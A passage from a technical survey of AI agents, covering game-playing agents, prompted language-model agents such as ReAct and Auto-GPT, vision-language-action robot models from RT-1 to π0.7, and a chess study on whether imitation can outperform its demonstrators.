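| All other domains (no RL practice) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The gains appeared almost entirely where the agent had practiced. Szot and colleagues explain the gains by noting that demonstrations of success rarely show how to recover from a mistake, the weakness that Ross and colleagues had analyzed. In a separate test on the picking task with a smaller model, online RL raised success from 57% to 83%. Imitating 10,000 of the model's own successes and offline RL on 10,000 of its own runs both lowered success. RoboCat, however, had improved by imitating its own recordings, so training on such data isn't always harmful.

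In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind built an agent for 3D video games on Gemini, Google's family of language models. The agent takes the screen image as input and outputs keyboard and mouse commands as text. Most of its gameplay data came from people, and many of the recordings show one person giving instructions while another plays. The team first trained the agent on this data with supervised learning, then used RL on tasks where a program could check for success.

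SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players in the games it had trained on. Some of the improvement must come from Gemini, since SIMA 1 had no pretrained language model. But without gameplay training, a small Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks and a larger one on 7.0%, so a bigger model with more text and image training still could not play well at that point.

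The team then removed people from the training loop. In ASKA, a Viking survival game new to SIMA 2, one Gemini model proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter. It eventually passed them all and exceeded the average score of experienced human players.

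Those scores came from the same kind of judge that had guided the training, so they could overstate the improvement, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models for text. The team also tested the agent with a person guiding it through the game, and the improved version got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. The proposed tasks, the scores and the practice are all part of optimization at training time. A language model judges success in this loop, whereas Gato's Atari data relied on the game's own score.

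Among computer-use agents, OmniActor imitates recorded actions, while NaviMaster, another 2025 system that covers both screens and physical navigation, uses RL with a reward based on distance from the target. Published scores can also reflect selection among repeated attempts. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports near-human or better results in most of a set of unfamiliar browser games, but it counts the best of at least five attempts at each game, which favors an agent whose results vary.

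## Agents built on pretrained language models

Gato needed recordings of agents performing a task before it could do the task itself. A large language model has already learned to predict a great deal of text in which people want something, make plans and carry them out. A user can therefore state a goal in words, and the model's continuation will often be a reasonable step toward it. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers built agents this way, often without changing the model's weights.

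### Why a prompt can supply a goal

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave the clearest explanation of why this can work. Suppose each writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and then produces a text $U$. The training data are samples from

$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(B,D)\,p(I \mid B,D)\,p(U \mid I)$$

The model receives only the text $U$, but working out what kind of writer produced the beginning of a document helps it predict the rest. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text the models generate.

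A toy experiment shows both effects. Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels, and it generated the three kinds of article in nearly equal shares. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the output matched that type. The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, because its articles contradict one another, and it behaves like a particular author only when something, such as the starting state, specifies that author.

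With a real language model, the prompt can select which kind of author the model imitates. Andreas cites an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, and the model's weights did not change.

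A stated goal works much like the desired return in Decision Transformer, since both determine which part of the recorded behavior the model continues, though a sentence can specify far more than a number. But the model still predicts what a writer with that goal would do, which may not be the best way to achieve it. Even when prompted to answer as Professor Smith, the model got 42% of the questions wrong.

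Andreas also lists ways the models of 2022 fell short as agents. They couldn't form long-term memories, their input was limited to a few thousand tokens, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't carry out an open-ended search. Writing out intermediate steps partly gets around the last problem, but it uses up the limited input. Much of the later engineering tried to make up for these limits from outside the model.

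### Starting a policy from a language model

One approach uses text pretraining only to give ordinary policy training a better starting point. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) started Decision Transformer from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and then trained it on recorded runs as usual. It averaged 80.1 on the nine D4RL locomotion tasks, compared with 74.7 for the original. A much smaller model, the size of Decision Transformer and pretrained only on Wikipedia articles, averaged 78.3 and finished training more than four times as fast.

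Some of the improvement may have other causes. Reid and colleagues copied the Decision Transformer scores from the original paper, stopped their own training early, and added a loss term that pulled the new inputs toward the model's word vectors. Still, the type of pretraining mattered. A network with GPT-2's architecture pretrained to predict image pixels averaged only 3.7.

Knowledge of human goals can't explain this result, because a simulated robot's joint angles have nothing to do with Wikipedia. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022), Li, Puig and colleagues chose tasks where such knowledge might matter, such as putting two apples in a fridge in a simulated home. They gave a pretrained GPT-2 the goal, the current observation and the history as a sequence, and trained it to imitate a planner with access to hidden information. They report that task completion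 improved by 43.6% on goals that combined familiar objects in new ways.

The pretrained weights account for only part of that. When Li and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, success fell by 11.2%, and performance also dropped sharply when they compressed each observation into a single vector. Replacing the English descriptions with an arbitrary code made almost no difference. The network therefore seems to have gained a general ability to process sequences and made little use of what the words meant. In both studies, researchers also had to retrain the model for each environment.

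### Choosing steps that are both useful and possible

A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this in a system called SayCan. Their kitchen robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Instead of letting the model write freely, the program has it score every description on the list as the next step, and multiplies that score by an estimate of whether the skill would work:

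$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $i$ is the user's instruction, $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ the current state, and $c_\pi$ the event that the skill succeeds. Suppose no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, while their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The program then adds that step to the text and scores the list of skills again, repeating until "done" scores highest.

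Ahn and colleagues used a value function as the success estimate, training it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing the skill. They found that cloned policies carried out the skills better than policies trained by reinforcement learning. Including the success estimate nearly doubled performance on 101 tasks in a real kitchen.

SayCan is a clear case of run-time selection, with an easily understood scoring rule. But its value function covers only one short skill at a time, and no part of the system estimates whether the whole plan will work. The judgment that a sponge is useful for a spill comes from text prediction alone.

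### One ReAct episode

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let a language model write notes to itself, called thoughts, between actions. A thought has no effect on the environment, but it stays in the input and so influences later predictions. The model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and its weights stayed fixed.

One of their tests was ALFWorld, a household game played entirely in text. The prompt contains two examples, written out by a person, of someone solving the same type of task. Then come a description of a new kitchen and the instruction to put a clean knife on a countertop. In one recorded game, the model proceeded as follows:

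1. It writes a plan: find a knife, clean it at the sink, then put it on a countertop.
2. It lists places where a knife is likely to be and starts checking them. It visits six cabinets, three drawers and a countertop without success. Six of these are closed, and it never opens them.
3. The second countertop has a knife. The model notes this, takes the knife, and writes that it must now go to the sink.
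4. It goes there, cleans the knife, and writes that the knife now belongs on the first countertop.
5. It returns to that countertop and puts the knife down, which completes the task after 16 actions and five thoughts.

Yao and colleagues ran the same game with two other prompts. Without thoughts, the model found the same knife but tried to clean it before going to the sink. The game returned a message that nothing had happened, and the model kept repeating a short cycle of commands. With the other prompt, thoughts could only restate the current goal or subgoal. The model wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", put the dirty one on the countertop, and then kept trying to put it there again.

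### Where the goal is represented

All three runs used the same weights, game and instruction, so these can't explain why only one succeeded. The runs differed in the examples in the prompt and in the text the model then wrote.

The prompt states the user's goal, so a different instruction would make the same model look for a different object. The surrounding program passes commands to the game and adds the replies to the input, but it does no planning and never gives the model a reward. The weights supply general knowledge, such as the fact that people wash things in sinks, and a tendency to continue a text consistently with its stated aims, but they contain no information about this particular knife.

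The thoughts restate the goal, and the model can follow the restatement when it differs from the original, as happened with the "clean knife". Yao and colleagues also showed that the model could complete a task it had been failing after a person edited two of its thoughts. Because people can read and edit the thoughts, such an agent is unusually easy to inspect and correct. The network may also represent the goal internally, as Andreas's experiments would lead one to expect.

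Across 134 games, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71% of the time, and the six averaged 57%. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%, and an agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task reached 37%.

These figures suggest that the thoughts help the model plan, but the knife episode gives a reason for doubt. Its opening plan is the plan from a human-written example about cleaning a lettuce, with the nouns changed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that performance depended on this close similarity between the examples and the task rather than on mixing reasoning with action. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt the model's performance. The two sets of results are compatible if the thoughts were mostly adapted from a plan that a person had already worked out for a nearly identical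 task.

### Learning to browse and storing skills

Prompting works less well when the model wasn't trained on the action format. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only web browser with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting passages. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using it to answer questions and trained GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, to imitate the commands. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between answers and used most of them to train a reward model.

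The best version combined cloning with best-of-64 sampling, in which the reward model picked the best of 64 answers. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the cloned model's single answers 68% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model beat the clone only 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that sampling did better partly because web pages are unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites before the reward model scores the results. The goal of answering well thus came partly from the question, partly from habits copied from people, and partly from the separate reward model.

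*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that learned without training its network. The agent used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to play Minecraft, an open-ended building and exploration game. GPT-4 writes each new skill as a short program, and the agent stores the programs that work in a library for later programs to call. The agent found more new items and reached more advanced tools than the earlier agents it was compared with, and it could use its library in a newly generated world. Keeping only programs that work is also a form of selection, but the results accumulate in readable code rather than in the weights. The library also provides some of the long-term memory that Andreas found missing.

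### Auto-GPT's open-ended loop

Auto-GPT, an open-source program that became famous in the spring of 2023, removed most of the remaining human guidance. The user states a goal once, and the program prompts a language model for thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command. It then carries out the command, stores the result in memory and prompts the model again. Auto-GPT matches in outline the agent that early writing on AI risk had described, since it pursues a stated goal for as long as it takes, but it often failed to finish simple tasks.

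*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) measured this on ALFWorld and on WebShop, the simulated shopping site that Putta and colleagues later used for tree search. The table compares the paper's results with those of Yao and colleagues, as percentages of tasks completed.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, actions only | 45 | 30.1 |
| PaLM with ReAct | 71 | 40.0 |
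| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 8.2 | 14 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 48.5 | 24 |

The WebShop figures are only roughly comparable, because Yang and colleagues used 50 shopping tasks and Yao and colleagues used 500. A fifth model, the open-weight Vicuna, completed no WebShop tasks because it couldn't produce commands in the required format. Expert human shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time.

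GPT-4 did worse in this loop than the older PaLM did with ReAct, most likely because of the prompt. ReAct's examples showed complete solutions to similar tasks, while Auto-GPT's showed only how to call each tool. Yang and colleagues suspect that the lack of complete examples held back the weaker models in particular, which fits the later finding about similarity. When they added suggestions from a small model trained by imitation on WebShop, GPT-4's success rate rose from 24% to as much as 32%. Random suggestions halved GPT-3.5's success rate.

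Long tasks made these problems worse because mistakes compound and the models recovered poorly from them. Yao and colleagues had already seen ReAct get stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yang and colleagues also point to weak long-term memory, limits on input length and the lack of firm control over what the model does. *AutoGen* (2023), which presents a rival framework, reports that Auto-GPT had trouble with tasks involving complex rules and that getting it to follow the instructions for a set of browser tasks was hard.

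Giving a pretrained language model an explicit goal and a loop was not enough to make it a capable agent. The failures are weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave in the same loop. Andreas warned that a prompt can just as easily make a model imitate someone with harmful intentions. Improvements in following stated goals also make a model better at pursuing harmful ones.

### Agents in late 2026

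Newer agents use the same basic loop with far better models. The agent in *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) operates ordinary computers. It receives an instruction, a screenshot or the output of the last command, and the history so far. It then writes its next actions as text, such as a click at certain screen coordinates or a shell command. As in ReAct, the instruction supplies the goal.

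The main change is that developers now commonly train agents on their own attempts, often with reinforcement learning, which can change a model's goals as well as how well it acts. Yao and colleagues had already found that a small version of PaLM improved greatly after imitating 3,000 successful ReAct runs. In a 2024 system by Szot and colleagues, the program restricts the model's output during training to valid actions, such as "pick apple". A separate value network guides the updates but is not part of the finished agent, so users have no value estimate to inspect or switch off.

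Yu and colleagues argue that training only on a model's own attempts brings diminishing returns, because the model explores little beyond what it can already do. Their system therefore also searches the internet for software tutorials covering more than 650 applications. It breaks the recorded workflows into reusable pieces and combines these into new tasks, each with a program that checks whether the task was completed. It can run more than 2,000 virtual computers at once. When an attempt goes wrong, the system can return to a saved state and retry, which is usually impossible on a live website. With these checks, training data is again selected by outcome, although the finished agent still gets its goal from a sentence.

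The resulting model has 27 billion parameters, small by current standards. It scored 80.2 on OSWorld Verified, a widely used benchmark of tasks in everyday desktop software. It scored much lower on other benchmarks: 43.9 on WeaveBench, 36.9 on OSWorld 2.0 and 25.0 on Agents' Last Exam. Yu and colleagues describe its results as approaching those of much larger and proprietary models. Agents of this kind can now complete most of the tasks in the older OSWorld Verified, but they still fail most of those in the newer benchmarks.

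## Vision-language-action models: robot actions as tokens

In SayCan, a language model chose the next skill and a separate network moved the arm. The second network learned only from robot data, so the language model's general knowledge could affect which skill the robot used but not how it moved. A vision-language-action model (VLA) does both jobs with one network. It starts as a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, and is then trained on robot recordings to output movements too. The simplest way to output a movement is to write it as a short string of integers.

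### RT-1: a command in eleven numbers

The integer format came from *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a smaller transformer that was not built on a vision-language model. It learned from about 130,000 human demonstrations covering more than 700 instructions, gathered over 17 months with 13 robots in kitchens. The model receives an instruction and the last six camera images. It outputs eleven numbers: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the run. As in Gato, binning turns each number into a token, here with 256 equal bins per number.

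RT-1 has only 35 million parameters because it has to issue three commands per second. To save time, it compresses each image into eight tokens before the transformer processes it. It carried out instructions from its training data 97% of the time.

The RT-1 paper defines the goal as a policy that maximizes average reward, where a run earns 1 if the robot carried out the instruction and 0 otherwise. But it trains the policy by behavior cloning on successful runs, with no reward in the loss. The reward serves only as a simple filter on which runs the model imitates during training.

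### Decoding an RT-2 command

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) applied this format to two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X (in versions with 5 and 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion). It presents control as question answering. The input is a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and the answer is a string of eight integers. For picking up a chocolate bar, one answer was "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".

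Bin $k$ of a range from $l$ to $u$ stands for the value at its center:

$$x = l + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{u - l}{256}$$

The table decodes the string under the illustrative assumption that one command can move the hand up to 10 cm and turn it up to 30 degrees in either direction.

| Number | What it controls | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to end the run | Presumably "continue" |
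| 128 | Shift along the x axis | +0.04 cm |
| 124 | Shift along the y axis | −0.27 cm |
| 136 | Shift along the z axis | +0.66 cm |
| 121 | Turn about the x axis | −1.5° |
| 158 | Turn about the y axis | +7.1° |
| 111 | Turn about the z axis | −3.9° |
| 255 | Gripper extension | Top of the range |

The hand moves less than a centimeter and tilts slightly. The robot then takes a new picture, and the model answers the question again.

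PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, so its vocabulary didn't need to change. For PaLM-E, Brohan and colleagues turned the 256 least-used tokens into action tokens. When the model controls a robot, the program lets it output only valid action tokens. Training still uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which makes it behavior cloning. Between half and two thirds of the training examples came from robots. The rest were web images with captions or questions, which helped the model retain what it had learned earlier.

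### What web data added

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. The table gives success rates in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for easier cases and the second for harder ones.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55B) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions seen in training | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Unseen objects | 31 / 43 | 70 / 62 | 84 / 76 |
| Unseen backgrounds | 71 / 9 | 96 / 48 | 75 / 71 |
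| Unseen environments | 26 / 14 | 63 / 35 | 36 / 33 |
| Instructions that mention symbols | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| Instructions that need reasoning | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| Instructions that mention people | 20 | 53 | 43 |

The larger networks outperformed RT-1 when objects, surroundings or words were new, but not on familiar instructions. The last three rows cover requests such as putting a can near the number 3, moving an apple to the "vaso verde" (Spanish for green glass) and moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift. The robot data contained no such requests, so the model must have learned these concepts elsewhere. Arithmetic remained hard for the two versions of RT-2, which succeeded 25% and 35% of the time when the instruction involved a sum such as two plus one.

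RT-2 is also far larger than RT-1, but size alone does not explain the difference. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch on robot data averaged a 9% success rate on unseen objects, backgrounds and environments. Starting from the pretrained weights raised this to 42%, and keeping web data in the training mix raised it only to 44%. Web data mattered more for the 55-billion-parameter version, raising the average from 52% to 63%. One caveat is that PaLM-E's earlier training included robot images resembling some of the test scenes, though without any arm movements.

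### What web data did not add

RT-2 learned no new motions from the web, so its physical skills were limited to those in the robot data, such as picking things up, knocking them over, standing them upright, and opening and closing drawers. It did poorly at grasping an object by a particular part, such as a handle, and at wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. In a separate set of pushing tasks, a smaller version trained on blocks had to push other objects. It moved to the right object but couldn't control it, and a pen rolled off the table.

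One would expect this from the training data. A model can learn from captions and questions about images which object is a strawberry, but they don't record the forces and joint angles needed to pick one up. Brohan and colleagues suggested that videos of people might supply some of the missing skills.

Brohan and colleagues also trained a version of RT-2 to write a short plan in words before the integers. When asked for something to use as a hammer, it chose a rock. The plan works like a ReAct thought. They report only examples of this behavior, not success rates.

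### The limits of one token per number

With the assumed range of 20 cm, each bin is about 0.8 mm wide. That is precise enough for grasping a can but coarse for plugging in a cable. Speed is a bigger problem. The largest RT-2 ran on remote servers and issued one to three commands per second, and the 5-billion-parameter version issued about five. Dexterous work such as folding laundry can require 50 commands per second. If each command has seven numbers, the network has to produce 350 tokens, one after another, for each second of movement.

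High control rates also make training harder. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, built on the language model Llama 2 and trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. The model uses the same kind of bins. It worked well on data recorded at low rates but struggled with a dataset recorded at a higher rate, as *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) points out.

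They explain why with a small experiment. A transformer had to predict smooth curves through four random points, each sampled at 25 to 800 time steps. The curves were equally complicated at every sampling rate, but the error rose steeply as the samples got closer together, until the network simply repeated the first value. When samples are close together, each token is nearly always the same as the previous one, so copying it gives a low loss, and the tokens provide little information about where the curve is going.

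### FAST: compressing the actions

FAST removes the repetition before training. It takes a chunk of future actions and compresses it much as the JPEG format compresses a photograph:

1. The program rescales each dimension so that all but the most extreme 2% of its values lie between −1 and 1.
2. It rewrites each dimension's curve as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast (the discrete cosine transform).
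3. It multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds to a whole number. Robot movements are mostly smooth, so most of the fast waves become zero.
4. It lists the slowest waves of all dimensions first, then merges common runs of numbers into single tokens. Language models use the same merging method, byte-pair encoding, to build words from letters.

If an action stays the same for 50 steps, binning produces 50 identical tokens, while the cosine transform leaves a single nonzero number. The slow waves come first because they describe the overall shape of the movement, and Pertsch and colleagues found that predicting this shape first made the robot's behavior more stable. To run the robot, the program reverses the steps, of which only the rounding loses information.

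In the curve experiment, compressed tokens kept the error low at every sampling rate. On real robots, a model trained with FAST needed as little as a fifth of the training time to match one with continuous output. But it still generated tokens one by one, which made it slow to run.

### π0: continuous actions by flow matching

The continuous model in that comparison was π0, from the US start-up Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (*π0*, 2024) started from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and added a network of 300 million, the "action expert". Together they output 50 actions at once as ordinary decimal numbers, using a method called flow matching.

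In training, the program takes a recorded chunk of actions $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and blends the two:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1 - \tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded chunk. The network receives the blend along with the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. It learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. When the robot runs, no recorded chunk exists, so the program starts from fresh noise and follows the network's predicted direction $v_\theta$ in ten small steps:

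$$A^{\tau + 0.1} = A^\tau + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^\tau, \text{observation})$$

Suppose the chunk is a single number, the demonstrator's action was 0.8, and the noise is −0.4. The right direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Each step adds a tenth of that, 0.12, so after ten steps the number has gone from −0.4 to 0.8.

Starting from random noise matters when demonstrators behave differently. If half of them passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict a single action by minimizing squared error would average the two and steer into the obstacle. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead the robot to pass on different sides.

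The large model processes the images and instruction once per chunk, and only the small network runs at each of the ten steps. This lets π0 send a robot up to 50 commands per second. Black and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, then on a smaller set of high-quality ones for difficult tasks such as folding laundry. They kept the broader data because it included examples of recovering from mistakes.

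Tokens and flow matching have complementary strengths, and many developers now combine them. *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's next main model, first trained on FAST tokens and then added an action expert for fast control. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) cites evidence that training on tokens also preserves more of the original model's knowledge than training through a continuous output network.

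### VLA-0: plain integers as text

By 2025, most researchers in this area assumed that a good VLA needed special tokens or an added network. Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) used neither in *VLA-0*. They fine-tuned an unmodified vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on demonstrations to write the next several actions as integers separated by spaces. Because the numbers are plain text, an engineer can get finer control by allowing larger integers, without changing the vocabulary.

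On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, VLA-0 succeeded 94.7% of the time. The next-best model without large-scale robot pretraining reached 93.3%. The original OpenVLA, which had such pretraining, reached 76.5%, and a later version with a different output method reached 97.1%. On a real arm, VLA-0 beat a smaller VLA pretrained on data from the same type of robot by 12.5 points.

Two adjustments helped. At each step, the program averaged the current prediction for that moment with earlier ones, which added 2 points. In training, it randomly hid characters of the answer so that the model had to use the image instead of continuing a number pattern, which added 1.2 points. VLA-0 shows that writing actions as text need not reduce accuracy much, but it doesn't solve the speed problem. Without the averaging, it produced four actions per second on the real robot.

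### Models of 2026

*Vision-Language-Action Models*, a November 2026 survey, lists methods for outputting actions, from discrete tokens to flow matching and direct regression. Many models still run only a few times per second. They keep the robot moving smoothly by predicting a chunk of actions and computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), by the Meituan Robotics Team, applies the two-stage approach at a large scale. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about images and on FAST tokens from 15,060 hours of robot recordings. They then replaced the token output with a new flow-matching network, because the rounding in FAST makes the decoded actions slightly inaccurate. After further training on the 50 two-armed tasks of the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, the model succeeded 93.6% of the time. On RoboDojo, a harder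 benchmark that also tests memory and unfamiliar instructions, a version with added memory reached 15.73%, while the best VLA in the team's comparison reached 34.97%.

*PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), by the DeepCybo Team, keeps next-token prediction throughout. Its vocabulary includes words, 512 tokens for hand movements and about 16,000 for pieces of images, so one network can answer a question, continue a movement or predict what the scene will look like next. Its pretraining on physical tasks used only videos of people, the source that Brohan and colleagues had recommended. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, close to GPT-6 Astra's 73.3. The evidence for its actions is much weaker, because the team compared them with recorded trajectories and did not test them on a robot.

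In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) also found a benefit from keeping web data in the training mix. They trained NEO-VLA, a 2-billion-parameter model that uses flow matching, on tidy scenes from RoboTwin 2.0 and tested it on scenes with random changes. With image-and-text data in the mix, it succeeded 69.4% of the time and scored nearly as well as before on tests of visual understanding. With robot data alone, it succeeded 10.7% of the time and could no longer produce valid text. This 58.7-point gap is much larger than the gaps of 2 and 11 points in RT-2, so the size of the benefit depends on the model and the test.

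Physical Intelligence's latest main model, π0.7, has a 4-billion-parameter language model and an 860-million-parameter action expert, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can combine skills from different tasks to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and that a robot running it folded laundry without any laundry data from that robot. This goes beyond RT-2, which could apply its skills to new objects but showed little sign of combining them to do new tasks. The company used reinforcement learning to train an earlier model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, on the model's own attempts.

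In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that controls whole humanoid robots, including their feet and fingers. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, by Hansen and Xu, describes a second model that talks with people and plans tasks lasting several minutes, but leaves the movements to a VLA. This restores SayCan's division between planning and control, except that the controller is now also pretrained on language and images.

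### What the format shows about agency

The form of a network's output, whether words, integers or joint torques, doesn't determine what its training optimized. Behavior cloning and reinforcement learning can both produce a policy that outputs the same eight integers. In flow matching, the ten steps gradually turn noise into a sample of what demonstrators did in similar situations. None of the steps estimates what will happen if the robot carries out the actions, so flow matching doesn't add a search for good outcomes.

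A single robot can also combine the two kinds of training. In *CLIFT* (2026), an earlier Gemini Robotics model outputs a walking speed and joint angles for a humanoid's arms and hands. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, follows these commands by controlling all the joints and keeps the robot balanced.

The shared format changes what can influence a robot's movements. RT-2 could act on a Spanish phrase or a celebrity's name because the same weights handled text and action. Harmful knowledge or instructions could influence movements in the same way, and so could knowledge of what is dangerous. *Actions as Language* (2025) warns that standard VLA training often sacrifices the model's reasoning to predict movements. Its alternative, describing movements in ordinary sentences, left the model able to reason about safety risks.

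Vision-language-action models may follow instructions less closely than their success rates suggest. Fan and colleagues tested NEO-VLA on variations of familiar LIBERO tasks. It succeeded 98.0% of the time when they reworded the instruction but only 6.3% when they changed the task. OpenVLA scored 97.3% and 0%. A model that mostly recognized the scene and repeated the task it had learned there would produce the same pattern, so the high score for rewording is weak evidence of understanding. The instruction does have some effect on NEO-VLA, since hiding it from part of the network changed the model's predicted actions.

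*Meituan-Robotics-0* describes a similar failure, in which the robot sometimes grasped a box when it was supposed to align it. These robots seem to repeat common behavior from their training data, which is a typical weakness of imitation and is not evidence of a competing goal. The new tasks reported for π0.7 suggest that this weakness is not inherent to VLAs. As the weakness shrinks, the text a robot receives will affect its behavior more.

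## Can a model trained by imitation outperform its demonstrators?

If a model could at best match the people or programs it learned from, imitation alone could not produce an agent that plans better than everyone, and much of the worry about reward-maximizing agents would not apply to it. There is a short proof of this limit, but it depends on two assumptions that real systems often break.

### The averaging argument

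Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the proof. Suppose $k$ demonstrators choose moves in the same kinds of positions, and each recorded move is equally likely to come from any of them. A perfectly trained model $\hat f$ matches the frequencies in the data, so it is the average of the demonstrators' policies $f_1,\dots,f_k$. If $R$ is the average reward, then

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

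If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model finds it 60% of the time, which is their average. It can't beat the best player, because an average is never larger than the largest number in it. More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, since the proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit any function.

The proof applies to moves scored one at a time. The conclusion also holds for complete games if the model is given the full record of moves, faces the same opponents, and learned from players who used only information in the record. The model then produces the same mixture of games as the demonstrators did.

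The two assumptions are that every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the program samples from the model's probabilities without changing them.

### Low temperature as a vote

Programs that sample from language models usually do change the probabilities, using a setting called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$p_\tau(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\tau}$$

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable output.

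Suppose three players face three positions, each with one good move. Player A errs only in position 1, B only in position 2, and C only in position 3, so each finds the good move two thirds of the time. In position 1, the model gives the good move a probability of 2/3, because B and C play it, and A's mistake a probability of 1/3. The other two positions work the same way. At a temperature of 1, the model is right two thirds of the time, like each of the players. At 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities, which makes their ratio 4 to 1, so the model is right 80% of the time. At 0.1, it is right 99.9% of the time.

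Low temperature acts as a vote among the demonstrators, so it also repeats their shared mistakes. If A and B make the same mistake in position 1, that mistake has a probability of 2/3, and a model at very low temperature makes it every time, even though C avoids it.

A model that always plays its most probable move will find the good move if its demonstrators choose that move more often than any other, even without a majority. For example, ten players could each understand a different tenth of all positions and otherwise pick at random from 20 moves. A model that imitates them all gives the good move a probability of 14.5% in any position and each of the others 4.5%. It plays the good move 14.5% of the time if it samples at a temperature of 1, which matches each player's average, but every time if it always takes the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this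 result. They also prove that a model can outperform a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes chooses at random.

### Chess players rated 1000

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess. Each model learned only from games between players rated below a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models read each game's moves and final result as text, one character at a time. The text didn't include ratings, board positions or rules, so the models had to work out the position from the moves. The researchers rated each model by playing 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

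At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The first model exceeded the strongest players in its data by 450 to 500 points. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point advantage can expect to score about 93% of the available points. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its sources, as expected from the averaging argument.

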